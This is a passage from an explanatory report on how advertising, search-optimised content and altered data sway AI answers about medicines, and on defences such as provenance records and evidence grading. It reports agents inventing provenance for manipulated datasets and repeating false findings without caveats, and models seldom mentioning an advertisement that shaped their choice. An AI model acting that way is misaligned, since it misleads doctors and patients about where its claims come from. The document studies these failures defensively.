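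The team gave 33 cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. Sometimes it received only the case, and sometimes it first received a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled as paid. The advertisement described the product but contained no instruction to recommend it. Nothing else changed, so any consistent difference in the answers came from the advertisement. The team analysed 258,559 responses.

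The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. If no answers switched away from the advertised drug, the advertisement changed about one in five of the answers that would otherwise have named another drug. The share rose from 0% to 100% in four combinations of a model and a case, two of which involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

The odds increased by about 69%, which is within the range DeJong and colleagues found for doctors who had accepted a company's meal. The two studies are too different to compare closely, but the experiment gives better evidence of cause because the researchers chose when to show the model an advertisement.

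The effect varied by developer. It was more than 20 percentage points for each of the three Gemini models from Google and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models in the test, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no clear effect. Differences in training therefore seem to make some models much harder to sway, but the experiment doesn't identify which differences matter. The team tested the versions available in February 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

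The advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or of drugs that were clearly worse for the patient. The models apparently rejected a product when there was good reason to, and recommended the advertised drug mainly when several drugs were acceptable.

In some cases, the models also wrote explanations of their choices, but only 29.9% of these mentioned the advertisement, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence didn't change. When a model chose the advertised drug, its explanation repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% when it chose something else. That gap probably overstates the advertisement's influence, because an explanation for choosing a drug is likely to mention its advantages, which the advertisement also lists. A fairer comparison would be with explanations for the same drug from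 models that hadn't seen the advertisement.

The experiment used one advertisement and one question per conversation. The team did not study whether the change in the models' answers would affect what doctors prescribe or what patients ask for.

### Why the shift is hard to detect

Most tests of medical AI compare each answer with a guideline and mark it right or wrong. Suppose a guideline accepts four drugs for a condition, and a model answers questions about 100 patients, first without any advertising and then with an advertisement for drug A. These invented figures show a shift of about the average size in the experiment:

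| Drug recommended | Without advertisement | With advertisement for A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35 patients | 48 patients |
| B | 30 | 24 |
| C | 20 | 16 |
| D | 15 | 12 |

The model scores 100% both times. A doctor who checked every one of the answers would find nothing to correct.

The shift appears only when someone asks the same questions with and without the advertisement and counts how often each drug is recommended. For a difference of this size, an auditor would need about 240 answers with the advertisement and 240 without it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A patient or doctor who sees one answer cannot notice the shift. A hospital might notice that its doctors were prescribing more of drug A, but a new trial, a price cut or a visit from a sales representative could also explain that.

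Omar and colleagues recommend that developers and health systems run this comparison themselves. They also want companies to disclose when an AI system has been shown advertising, and to keep promotional material away from clinical advice. Jeannot, a physician, suggests that doctors ask the model what the alternatives are and why it recommended one drug over them. This is sensible, but the answer may not reveal an advertisement's influence, because most explanations in the experiment didn't mention the advertisement.

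If all four drugs are acceptable, the shift may make little difference to many patients' health. It can still matter, because drugs that a guideline treats as equals can differ in price and side effects, and doctors usually know more about the long-term risks of older ones. Companies rarely advertise old, cheap drugs, so advertising would tend to move recommendations away from them.

### Services that live on advertising

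OpenEvidence sells advertising space to drug companies. By early 2026 it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year, according to MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?*. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said doctors were asking more than 20 million questions a month. These figures imply that the company earned roughly 40 cents per question. Investors valued it at $12 billion at the time. By October it was valued at $15 billion, according to Stenlund (2026), in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, a Swedish business report that also notes growing questions about the service's reliability.

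Michael Robinson, whose firm invested in OpenEvidence, told MedCity News that US drug companies spend $20 billion to $25 billion a year on digital advertising. OpenEvidence appeals to advertisers partly because it can reach doctors during a search, when their interest is highest. Its privacy policy lets it collect information about which topics clinicians engage with and tailor advertisements to their specialty and interests. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, also sells marketing to drug companies, but MedCity News suggests that doctors use OpenEvidence more regularly and so are more likely to see its advertisements.

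Nadler says that in OpenEvidence "the ad and the answer are always separate". The software shows an advertisement during the few seconds it takes to find evidence and write an answer, and the advertisement disappears once the answer is ready.

If OpenEvidence's advertisements appear only on the doctor's screen, they can't influence the model, and the results of the Mount Sinai experiment may not apply to its answers. Omar and colleagues put the advertisement into the model's input, and they didn't test any specialist medical services. An auditor with access to OpenEvidence's logs could check fairly easily whether the text of an advertisement ever enters the model's input.

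Even if advertisements are kept out of the model's input, the doctor still sees one just before the answer. If the answer lists three acceptable drugs, the doctor might lean towards the advertised one, even though the advertiser had no influence on the text. Omar and colleagues showed their advertisements to models in the same order, but their results can't be used to predict how strongly a person would react.

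Advertising income could also affect the operator's decisions, such as which sources to index or how to rank them. Practice Fusion depended on drug advertising too, and later sold influence over its alerts. There is no evidence that OpenEvidence has done anything similar, and it has an obvious reason not to, since doctors would have little use for a service whose answers were for sale. But users can't see how the operator makes these decisions, so they largely have to trust that it is independent.

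OpenEvidence is also becoming available inside patient record software, where Practice Fusion's alerts appeared. In December 2026 the company announced that any US hospital could connect the service to its records system for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Doctors could then consult it in the same software they use to order treatment.

The case for advertising is that these services need funding, and subscriptions would put them out of reach of some of the doctors who need them most, such as those in small clinics without a medical library. Medical journals have also long printed drug advertisements, and doctors still read the articles. Jeannot nevertheless advises doctors with treatment questions to use a tool that cites its sources and shows no sponsored content. OpenEvidence cites its sources but shows sponsored content.

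General chatbots may be more exposed. Jeannot notes that in January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to introduce advertising in ChatGPT. Such advertisements could influence later answers only if their text becomes part of the conversation that the model reads. A model that browses the web might also read advertisements on the pages it opens, which would be closer to the conditions in the experiment.

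### Models that prefer famous brands

Models can favour a product without being shown any advertisement. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in which five models recommended drug products for more than 177,000 fictional patients. Each scenario specified the disease and the active ingredient, so the model only had to choose among products containing the same drug. On average there were 5.5 approved products, yet a single product received 97.5% of the first choices.

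The favoured products were mostly brand-name drugs, drugs highly visible in Google searches and drugs with their own Wikipedia pages. Replacing the real mix of prescriptions with the models' choices raised the projected annual cost to pharmacies by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. The real increase would probably be smaller, because pharmacists can often substitute a generic for a brand. Asking the models to prefer cheaper or generic products helped somewhat, but the models still concentrated on a few products.

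Marketing, the cause given in the headline of Wanjek's article, has surely helped to make some of these names famous. But a brand-name product is usually the first version of a drug to be sold, so early trials, news stories and textbooks may use its name for years before any generic exists. A model that learned from this text could prefer the brand even if the company had never advertised. The study found that visible products get recommended, but it can't show that a company would gain recommendations by paying for more visibility.

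### Generative engine optimisation

Public relations firms are already selling drug companies generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping online content so that AI systems cite it or repeat its message. The name comes from search engine optimisation, which aims to get a page near the top of search results. With GEO, the reader may never open the page, because the AI system has already summarised it.

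In 2026, the agency 5W published a ranking of the 25 largest drug companies by how often AI systems cite them. It put more than 60 questions that patients and consumers might ask to ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, and repeated each question five times per system. Eli Lilly received 12.5% of the citations and Novo Nordisk 11.5%, according to Everything PR, a trade publication. Merck came fifth, although it makes the cancer drug Keytruda, which the article calls the best-selling prescription drug in the world. The article's main conclusion is that spending on consumer advertising doesn't predict a company's share of citations.

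Ronn Torossian uses the same research as a sales pitch. He estimates that US drug companies spent $8 billion on advertising to consumers in 2024, argues that such advertising is "working less now", and advises the companies on what to do about AI systems. In a January 2026 survey by the market research firm EMARKETER, four in ten consumers who used AI tools to look up information had used them to research medicines, according to the firm's *AI citations reward pharma brands with stronger consumer visibility, name recognition*.

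These articles are good evidence that agencies want to influence AI answers about medicines and expect drug companies to pay for it, but poor evidence that it works, since the agencies profit if companies believe it does. The ranking counts citations, and an AI system might cite a company because of a lawsuit or a side effect rather than to recommend it. The results also depend on the questions. Lilly and Novo Nordisk sell the best-known weight-loss drugs, so a list with many questions about obesity would put them at the top. To show an effect, an agency would have to measure the answers before and after a campaign and compare them with answers about similar drugs that had no campaign.

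A company could still try to rank well in retrieval by publishing pages that use patients' wording and paying journals to make its papers free to read. The pages could be entirely accurate, since one-sided passages were enough to shift the answers in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. A publication planner of the kind Wyeth hired would already have the skills to do all of this.

### Shop listings and drug labels

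The best evidence that people may already be adapting their text to AI systems comes from Etsy, an online marketplace where independent sellers offer crafts and other goods. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) defines a "mecha-nudge" as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI systems without making things materially worse for people. A seller might make such a change by accident, for example by copying the style of a successful shop.

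Frey and Ethayarajh collected more than six million listings, about a million of them from before the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They had an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, decide whether to select or pass over each product. They then trained a smaller model to predict those decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without it. The better the text helps the prediction, the more usable information it contains, which they measured in bits:

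information = log₂(*p* with the text) − log₂(*p* without it)

Here *p* is the probability the smaller model assigned to the decision GPT-5-mini made. Because the researchers balanced the data so that half of the products were selected, *p* is 0.5 without the text. If the text raises *p* to 0.8, the listing contains about 0.68 bits of information, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

Listings from before ChatGPT contained 0.645 bits on average. Later listings contained 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the possible increase and roughly the effect of raising *p* from 0.78 to 0.86. The average jumped soon after ChatGPT came out, declined, and rose again after October 2024, when a new search feature let ChatGPT read current listings.

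Frey and Ethayarajh checked several other explanations. To test whether the cause was sellers writing their listings with AI, they had GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings, which raised the information by only 0.018 bits. They also tested whether listings had become clearer for everyone, but people who read the same listings found no improvement (a change of −0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014). The effect was larger than average for goods such as electronics and absent for art and books, whose buyers may dislike signs of AI.

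For comparison, the researchers used drug descriptions from DailyMed, a US collection of drug labels. Sellers can't easily adapt this text because companies write the labels to standard templates. The labels showed no detectable change after ChatGPT's release, so the change on Etsy wasn't part of a general trend in all text.

The study does not prove that sellers were trying to influence AI systems, or that ChatGPT caused the change. More information also doesn't necessarily make the model favour a product, since words such as "junk" made a listing more informative by making it easier to predict that the model would not choose the product. Among listings from after ChatGPT's release, those with more usable information had more customer reviews, a rough sign of sales. One extra bit of information was associated with 81.9% more reviews, but only 15.5% more when the researchers compared listings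 from the same seller and accounted for the listings' age.

The result for drug labels is mildly reassuring, because a service that answers from official labels uses text that companies can't freely reword to suit a model. But it doesn't show that regulation would stop a determined company. Frey and Ethayarajh chose labels because their format was fixed, and had no evidence that anyone had tried to change them. Like ICD-11, labels don't usually settle which of two drugs is better, so a service still needs other sources, where companies have much more freedom over the wording. Researchers could use the same method on drug companies' websites for patients to see whether those pages changed after 2022, as Etsy's listings did.

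## Can tracking the source of each claim protect the answers?

Many of the errors described so far happened because an AI system had a paper's text but not its history. Nothing in the model's input showed that a journal had retracted the paper, that several passages came from one trial, or that a drug's maker had paid for the study. An operator can attach these facts to each document in a provenance record, which lists where the document came from, who made and paid for it, and what has happened to it since.

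### What a record should hold

A useful record of a medical paper would have at least these seven fields. Crossref, one of the sources in the table, is an organisation where publishers register permanent identifiers (DOIs) for their papers.

| Field | Use | Where software can look |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Matches copies of the same paper | Crossref, PubMed |
| Version | Shows whether a corrected text has replaced this one | Crossref, the journal's website |
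| Retraction status | Lets the operator remove or label the paper | PubMed, Crossref |
| Funder | Shows who paid | The full paper |
| Authors' interests | Shows fees, shares and jobs | The full paper, sometimes PubMed |
| Trial registration number | Groups papers about the same trial | The paper, sometimes its abstract |
| Link to registered results | Allows a comparison with the paper | ClinicalTrials.gov |

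The registration number would have helped with the invented blood thinner, where the company's four passages all relied on one trial. Three reported it directly and should carry the same number, so software could count them as one study. The fourth was a review, and reviews don't have trial registration numbers.

### How complete the public records are

Retraction status is the easiest field to fill. Crossref bought Retraction Watch's database in September 2023 and made it free to download, according to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*. Staff update it every working day, and it now lists over 67,000 retractions. Each entry gives the paper's identifiers, the date and the reasons, so an operator could check an entire index every night. The database also includes some corrections and expressions of concern, but Crossref warns that its coverage of those is less complete. A nightly check might therefore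 miss a warning like the one on Study 329.

Sebo and Sebo (2025), in *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*, found 878 retracted papers from 131 leading medical journals. Retraction Watch listed 92.8% of them, PubMed 86.3% and Web of Science, a commercial database, 83.6%. In the worst of the nine specialties, Retraction Watch's share fell to 75% and PubMed's to 52%. The true figures are probably a little lower, because the 878 don't include retractions that all three databases missed. Combining the databases would catch more retractions than relying on any one of them.

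But the combined lists also contain mistakes. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) merged four lists into one of 49,924 items and checked 201 of them by hand. Only 57% were retracted papers, and 29% were retraction notices. An operator who deleted everything on the list would therefore also delete the documents that explain why papers were retracted.

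A retraction notice often doesn't appear on other copies of a paper. Researchers looked up 441 retracted public-health papers in 11 databases and similar resources, and fewer than half of the 2,800 or so records they found were marked as retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024). The file itself may not be marked either. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a study of emergency medicine in which only 39% of retracted papers had a retraction watermark. Software therefore has to look up a paper's status by its identifier rather than rely on the stored copy.

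Information about authors' financial interests is much less complete. PubMed added a field for conflicts of interest in 2017, but journals don't have to fill it in. Rogus, Ross and Lurie (2024), in *Adoption of the voluntary conflict of interest statement on PubMed*, found that 43% of articles from 2021 had a statement there, counting those that declared no conflicts. They also read 3,888 articles from 40 leading journals. Of the 1,174 that disclosed a financial interest, 63.3% had a statement on PubMed. The share was 84% for original research but 53% for reviews, where hidden company involvement was such a problem with rofecoxib.

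Journals differ in how often their disclosures appear on PubMed, and software could easily misinterpret the gaps. All 11 of the BMJ articles with a disclosed interest had a statement on PubMed, compared with one of 37 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If a system treated an empty field as "no conflict", it would rate the other 36 as independent. It should treat an empty field as unknown, or take the disclosure from the full paper if the operator has a licence for it.

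Funders are even harder to find without the full paper. In a sample of dental reviews, about two thirds of the full papers included a sponsorship statement, but 99% of the abstracts on PubMed did not, according to *Differences in the reporting of conflicts of interest and sponsorships*.

The links between papers and trial registries also have gaps. Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025), in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Investigators had published journal articles on 69% of them, but only 37% of those articles gave the registration number in the abstract. Software can also look for the paper through the trial's registry entry, but *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* reports that in a similar German sample, only 58% of published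 trials had a link to the paper in their ClinicalTrials.gov entry.

These were university trials, and the US law on reporting results covered only 8% of the Californian ones. For trials under that law, Malički and colleagues cite a tracker that put the reporting rate at 78% in April 2025. The links may therefore work better for the company trials that matter most here, although the team had no funding data to analyse.

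### An audit for research agents

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether AI agents, which can plan their own steps and find and analyse datasets without help, check where their data come from. The researchers altered copies of genuine public datasets on five topics to support a chosen conclusion, and added misleading descriptions. They placed the copies alongside genuine datasets on four data-sharing sites. The copies were private but looked public to the agents. One researcher altered the data and another wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a particular dataset.

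The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent reported the false findings without any caveat. The agents flagged the altered data in only 6% of runs, and when they did, they usually blamed a mistake rather than manipulation. Agents were misled less often when asked for a more critical analysis, but largely because they didn't download the altered data, and they weren't clearly better at recognising it.

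Some agents even invented a good provenance for the altered data. One falsely claimed that the researchers behind a dataset had registered their study in advance. Another claimed that a peer-reviewed paper had cited the altered dataset, when the paper had cited only the genuine one. An operator who asks a model to fill in provenance records should therefore have software check each entry against the original database.

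Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two defences in another 450 runs, 150 for each row of the table below. One was a "scientist persona", an instruction to be honest, rigorous and critical. The other added a provenance audit, in which the agent had to:

- look for credible papers that used the dataset;
- check signs of popularity, such as downloads;
- look for statistical anomalies;
- compare the dataset with others on the topic;
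- consider whether somebody had manipulated it.

| Defence | Used the altered data | At least partly misled | Flagged the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Scientist persona | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Persona and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

With the persona alone, 16.67% of runs still ended in the false findings with no caveat, while none did with the audit. Even with the audit, the agents used the altered data in 40% of runs, and in some of those the report included the false results with a warning. The audit also advised against using genuine datasets in three cases (2%) because they contained real anomalies.

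The comparison with other datasets had the strongest link to an agent's decision to rate a dataset as high-risk, followed by the search for anomalies. Both checks examine the numbers in the dataset. The checks on citations and popularity, which concern a dataset's reputation, had weaker links. Despite its name, the audit seems to have worked largely by testing the content.

The topics were immigration and birth rates, discrimination in hiring, traffic stops by police, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of AI on motivation. None was medical. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that medicine may be harder to distort because its facts are often better established, but that false medical data may also be harder to spot. The audit would be difficult for a new drug if its maker had run nearly all the trials, because there would be little independent data to compare.

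### Approved sources only

An operator can avoid some of this checking by admitting only sources it already trusts. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI tool of a reference service for doctors, draw only on clinical sources, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. Such a restriction would keep out the bixonimania blog posts and most web pages written to influence AI systems. It might not keep out the Cureus article, which had passed peer review.

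An evaluation published in Nature Medicine in 2026 compared these two tools with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. On 500 exam-style questions, they scored between 90.2% and 97.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate's tool 88.4%. On 500 items from HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians, the general models scored 77 to 88 out of 100, and the clinical tools scored 62.6 and 61.3. Twelve clinicians also rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing which system had written them, and they preferred the general models' answers.

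OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and of "irredeemable" flaws in their methods. A second study had the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 US physicians to compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, newer versions of GPT and Claude than the first study used, and the same Gemini model. OpenEvidence's share of wins was larger than its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and 38.8 points on source quality.

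This study also has limitations. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and the questions in the main analysis came from its own users. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company contacted completed the survey. Physicians in the main analysis judged source quality from the text alone, although the results were similar for a group that also saw the citations.

Neither study measured resistance to bias, because neither varied whether the sources were slanted. A model can do well on exam questions and still give distorted answers about particular drugs, as the poisoning experiments showed. The physicians in the second study might have preferred a slanted answer if it was clear and cited a famous journal. The Nature Medicine scores weaken the assumption that a clinical tool must give better answers because its sources are better. But they can't isolate the effect of restricting sources, because the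 companies don't publish which models they use or how they trained them.

To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give the same model the same questions with different indexes. If one index contained all the journal articles on a drug and another left out those the drug's maker had paid for, any consistent change in the recommendations would come from the sponsored papers.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

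Provenance records are easiest to use with retrieval, because the software can record which passages it gave the model. When a model answers from its training, tracing a claim means searching the training text. One method looks for long strings of words that appear in both the answer and the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the research institute Ai2, does this for Ai2's own models, whose training data are public. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model whose training data are secret.

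A word-for-word match shows where a phrase occurs but not why the model produced it. Searching for such matches also misses claims the model has paraphrased. A match may be in a news story that repeats a company's abstract, and somebody would still have to trace the story back to the trial.

Another method estimates how much a particular document changed the model. As the first section explained, each training step adjusts the parameters to lower a penalty. For each parameter, the software can calculate how quickly the penalty on the document would change if that parameter changed. This gives a list of numbers, *g*(document), and the same calculation for the answer gives *g*(answer). After one small training step on the document, the change in the penalty on the answer is approximately:

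change = −step size × (*g*(answer) · *g*(document))

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the step size is 0.01, and the lists are (3, 1) for the answer and (2, −1) for the document. The product is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so the penalty falls by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, which makes the answer about 5% more likely. A real model has billions of parameters and learns from an enormous number of documents, so a full calculation takes a great deal of computing. The parameters keep changing during training, so the effect of a single step is only a rough guide to a document's total influence.

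Developers could make claims easier to trace by keeping the source attached to each piece of training data. *A Dataset for Distilling Knowledge Priors from Literature for Therapeutic Design* (Jones, Maus and colleagues, 2025) provides 32.3 million short facts about molecules and proteins, with identifiers for their source papers. A developer could compare those identifiers with a retraction list and drop the affected facts before training. But the identifiers don't carry over into the trained model's parameters, so if a model had already learned a fact from a retracted paper, the developer would have to correct the model itself. The language model that extracted the facts also had instructions to state properties that hold outside their original context. For a claim about a treatment, that context would include the dose, the comparison drug and who funded the study.

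### A ghostwritten trial in a leading journal

Suppose the maker of the invented blood thinner hires a writer to report its trial, a well-known cardiologist signs the paper, and a leading journal publishes it. The provenance record has a genuine identifier, the current version and no retraction. It names the company as funder, lists the cardiologist's fees, and gives a valid registration number with a link to posted results. Every entry is accurate, but none shows who wrote the first draft or who approved it. A new field for this would depend on the people behind the paper to fill it in honestly.

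Public data on company payments to US doctors could reveal a fee that the cardiologist hadn't declared, but that wouldn't prove ghostwriting. The data would also miss some ghostwritten papers, since Fugh-Berman found no evidence that Wyeth paid academics for signing. The audit for research agents would probably pass the paper too, because other papers cite it and its numbers are real.

Three other checks could still find a problem:

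- **Comparison with the registry.** If the company had registered serious bleeding as a main outcome but the paper played it down, software could detect the mismatch. The posted results might also show the extra bleeds. Companies can edit a registry entry after a trial starts, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions, so software should use the one from before the first patient joined. For 36% of the Californian trials there was no such version, because investigators registered them late. Study 329 is older than the registry.
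- **A search for missing trials.** A registry search could reveal trials that the company had registered but never published, though perhaps not their results. Almost a fifth of the Californian trials had no results of any kind after five years, so a missing paper is common and doesn't prove that anybody hid a bad result.
- **Regulators' reviews.** The FDA's own analysis could show that the drug failed on its main outcome or that the paper left out harms, as it did for the antidepressants. However, the agency may have no review of an off-label use.

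These checks can catch a ghostwritten paper when the company's hidden involvement has changed which results appear. They would miss a paper that reported every planned outcome correctly but in flattering words. They would also miss a dose of the older drug that was too low for a fair comparison, since the registry and the paper would list the same dose. Someone with medical knowledge would have to notice that.

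Reviews are harder to check, and many of Wyeth's ghostwritten papers were reviews. Software could look up each trial that a review cites and search the registry for others that it omits. But the review published under John Eden's name called the evidence on hormones and breast cancer "inconsistent", and no database records whether that description was accurate.

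## Can grading the evidence protect the answers?

A provenance record can show who paid for a trial, but not how reliable its result is. To judge that, Cochrane's reviewers and many guideline panels use GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. An AI system that had these ratings could favour the stronger evidence, or at least warn a doctor when the evidence is weak. But reviewers can rate only the studies they find, so GRADE may not help when a company has withheld others.

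### How GRADE works

Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials can measure one outcome well and another badly. The rating starts at high for randomised trials and usually at low for observational studies. The claim that hormone pills protect the heart relied largely on observational studies, so it would have started at low no matter how many ghostwritten reviews repeated it.

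Reviewers then look for five problems. Each can lower the rating by a level, and a very serious one can lower it by two:

- Risk of bias: the studies had flawed methods, or too many patients dropped out.
- Inconsistency: the studies' results differ and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: there were too few patients or events to give a precise answer.
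- Publication bias: unfavourable studies are probably missing.

They can also raise a rating, almost always for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

*Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. Among low-risk passengers, the stockings cut symptomless blood clots in deep veins from 10 per 1,000 to 1, a finding rated high-certainty. The evidence on clots in surface veins was rated moderate because the confidence interval didn't rule out a small increase. The evidence on swelling was rated low because the researchers used an unvalidated, unblinded measure. An AI answer that called the evidence for stockings "high-certainty" would be right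 about only one of these three outcomes.

### One drug, graded twice

Suppose the invented drug from the section on selective publication is an antidepressant with a true effect size of 0.20. All ten of its trials were well run, with 200 suitable patients each, but the company published only the three most successful. A panel wants to know whether the drug works at all.

| Step | Three published trials | All ten trials |
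|---|---|---|
| Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | 0.38 (0.22 to 0.54) | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.29) |
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change |
| Indirectness | No change | No change |
| Imprecision | No change | No change |
| Publication bias | No change, unless the panel suspects it | No change |
| Rating | High | High |

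The ten results vary more than the three, but hardly more than they would by chance (I², the usual measure of inconsistency, is about 14%). Both bodies of evidence therefore get the top rating, although one makes the drug look nearly twice as good as it is.

A careful panel might lower the first rating to moderate, since three fairly small trials from the drug's maker are a classic reason to suspect publication bias. Searching the registry would be a better way to check than a funnel plot, the standard graph for spotting missing studies, which needs about ten trials. Under GRADE, a lower rating expresses doubt about the estimate but leaves it at 0.38. Reviewers would need the missing data to correct it.

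If the panel decides that only a benefit above 0.20 is worth having, the published trials keep their high rating because their confidence interval lies entirely above that threshold. The interval for all ten trials crosses it, so the rating for the complete record drops to moderate for imprecision. An AI system that preferred the higher rating would then choose the distorted published record.

The published antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues compared with the FDA's files had the same basic problem, though less extreme. Reviewers can take missing results into account when they know the trials exist. In a review of probiotics that Schünemann and colleagues also reproduce, only 11 of 16 trials reported adverse events, and the reviewers lowered the rating partly for that reason.

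### Filters, weights and labels

An operator could use ratings to filter out evidence below a certain level before it reaches the model. This is simple, but it can remove information about harm. Schünemann and colleagues point out that randomised trials may not report rare events such as suicide attempts, and encourage reviewers to look at non-randomised studies for rare or long-term effects. A filter that admitted only randomised trials would make some drugs look safer than they are.

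The operator could instead keep every document and add a term for quality to the ranking. Suppose a systematic review gets an evidence level of 1.0, a randomised trial 0.8, an observational study 0.4, and an expert's opinion or unsystematic review 0.1. One possible formula is:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × evidence level

This is how it would rank three of the six passages about the invented blood thinner, if the independent review is a systematic one:

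| Document | Similarity | Evidence level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review: one fewer stroke and one more serious bleed per 100 patients | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.895 |
| Abstract of the company's trial | 0.91 | 0.8 | 0.877 |
| Review signed by an academic, paid for by the company | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.660 |

When the software ranked by similarity alone, the independent review came sixth and the model never read it. The new formula is crude, but it improves the ranking by moving the independent review to first place and the company's review from second to sixth.

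But the weights are arbitrary. If evidence level counted for 0.2 instead of 0.3, the company's abstract would come first. In its training slides, Cochrane warns reviewers against scoring studies in a similar way, because different quality scales lead to different conclusions and the numerical weights have no justification. *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool* also objects to quality scores, noting that they have failed to separate studies at high risk of bias from those at low risk. An operator could at least check whether changing the weights changes an answer.

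Ratings can also serve as labels. In the probiotics table, the reviewers wrote that the treatment "probably decreases" diarrhoea in younger children, based on moderate-certainty evidence, and "may decrease" it in older ones, based on low-certainty evidence. A model could use the same wording in its answers, and a doctor would see the doubt without knowing what GRADE is. The model might still give a weak study too much weight, as Yun and colleagues found even when abstracts with spin were correctly labelled.

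### Systems that rank by quality

A GRADE rating applies to a body of evidence on one outcome, so most papers in an index don't have one. Developers have therefore used the type of study instead. *Med-R³* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to sort documents into six levels, from meta-analyses and systematic reviews at the top to background information and expert opinion at the bottom. *Med-R²* (2025) uses nine levels. When documents conflict, it removes those with lower ratings before the model answers.

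That rule would work well when a blog post contradicts a good trial. It could also remove a hospital study that found more bleeding than the company's trial reported, and the doctor would never learn that the two disagreed. Showing the model both documents with their evidence levels seems safer, even if the answer becomes less tidy.

*META-RAG* (2025) goes beyond a simple hierarchy. It first finds articles whose titles, abstracts and subject headings are similar to the question, then reorders and filters them by how reliable they are, how well they agree with one another and whether they apply to the patient. These steps resemble GRADE's checks for risk of bias, inconsistency and indirectness. However, agreement is a poor guide when unfavourable trials are missing. The three published trials of the invented antidepressant agree very well, and an eleventh trial that found no benefit would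 look like the exception.

Researchers could test whether such a system resists commercial influence by giving it a drug's published trials, then all the drug's trials, including unpublished ones, and measuring how much quality ranking reduces the difference between its answers. No such test appears to exist.

### Can models do the grading?

Somebody has to assign the ratings, and an index may contain millions of papers. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters to rate the evidence behind short medical claims. Among the models that gave usable answers, the median accuracy was 22%, slightly worse than choosing one of the four levels at random. Showing the models eight examples didn't help.

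A simple statistical program using the models' internal activations was about 47% accurate. Tayebi Arasteh takes this as evidence that the models contain a signal about evidence strength that they don't express. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were rated low, so always answering "low" would have scored 49%. The program did rank claims better than chance, although it relied largely on their wording.

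This was a hard test, because the models saw one sentence and none of the studies behind it. For about 96% of the graded claims, the level came from risk-of-bias scores in an automatically maintained database of trials, not from a GRADE panel. The results are a good reason not to ask a model to grade a claim without its supporting studies, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do with the full papers.

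Polzak and colleagues found, using questions from Cochrane reviews, that giving models the studies doesn't solve the problem by itself. Few studies compare models' full GRADE ratings with human reviewers', but several have tested how well models judge a trial's risk of bias, which is one part of the rating.

Cochrane's current tool for judging risk of bias, RoB 2, covers five areas, listed in *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* measured how often models' judgments matched those in Cochrane reviews and those of a separate group of reviewers. The figures below are for the effect of being assigned a treatment, whether or not patients stuck to it.

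| Area judged | Match with Cochrane reviews | Match with other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| How investigators assigned patients | 75% | 85% |
| Departures from the planned treatment | 57.5% | 65% |
| Missing outcome data | 70% | 83.8% |
| How investigators measured the outcome | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Choice of which result to report | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Overall | 57.5% | 65% |

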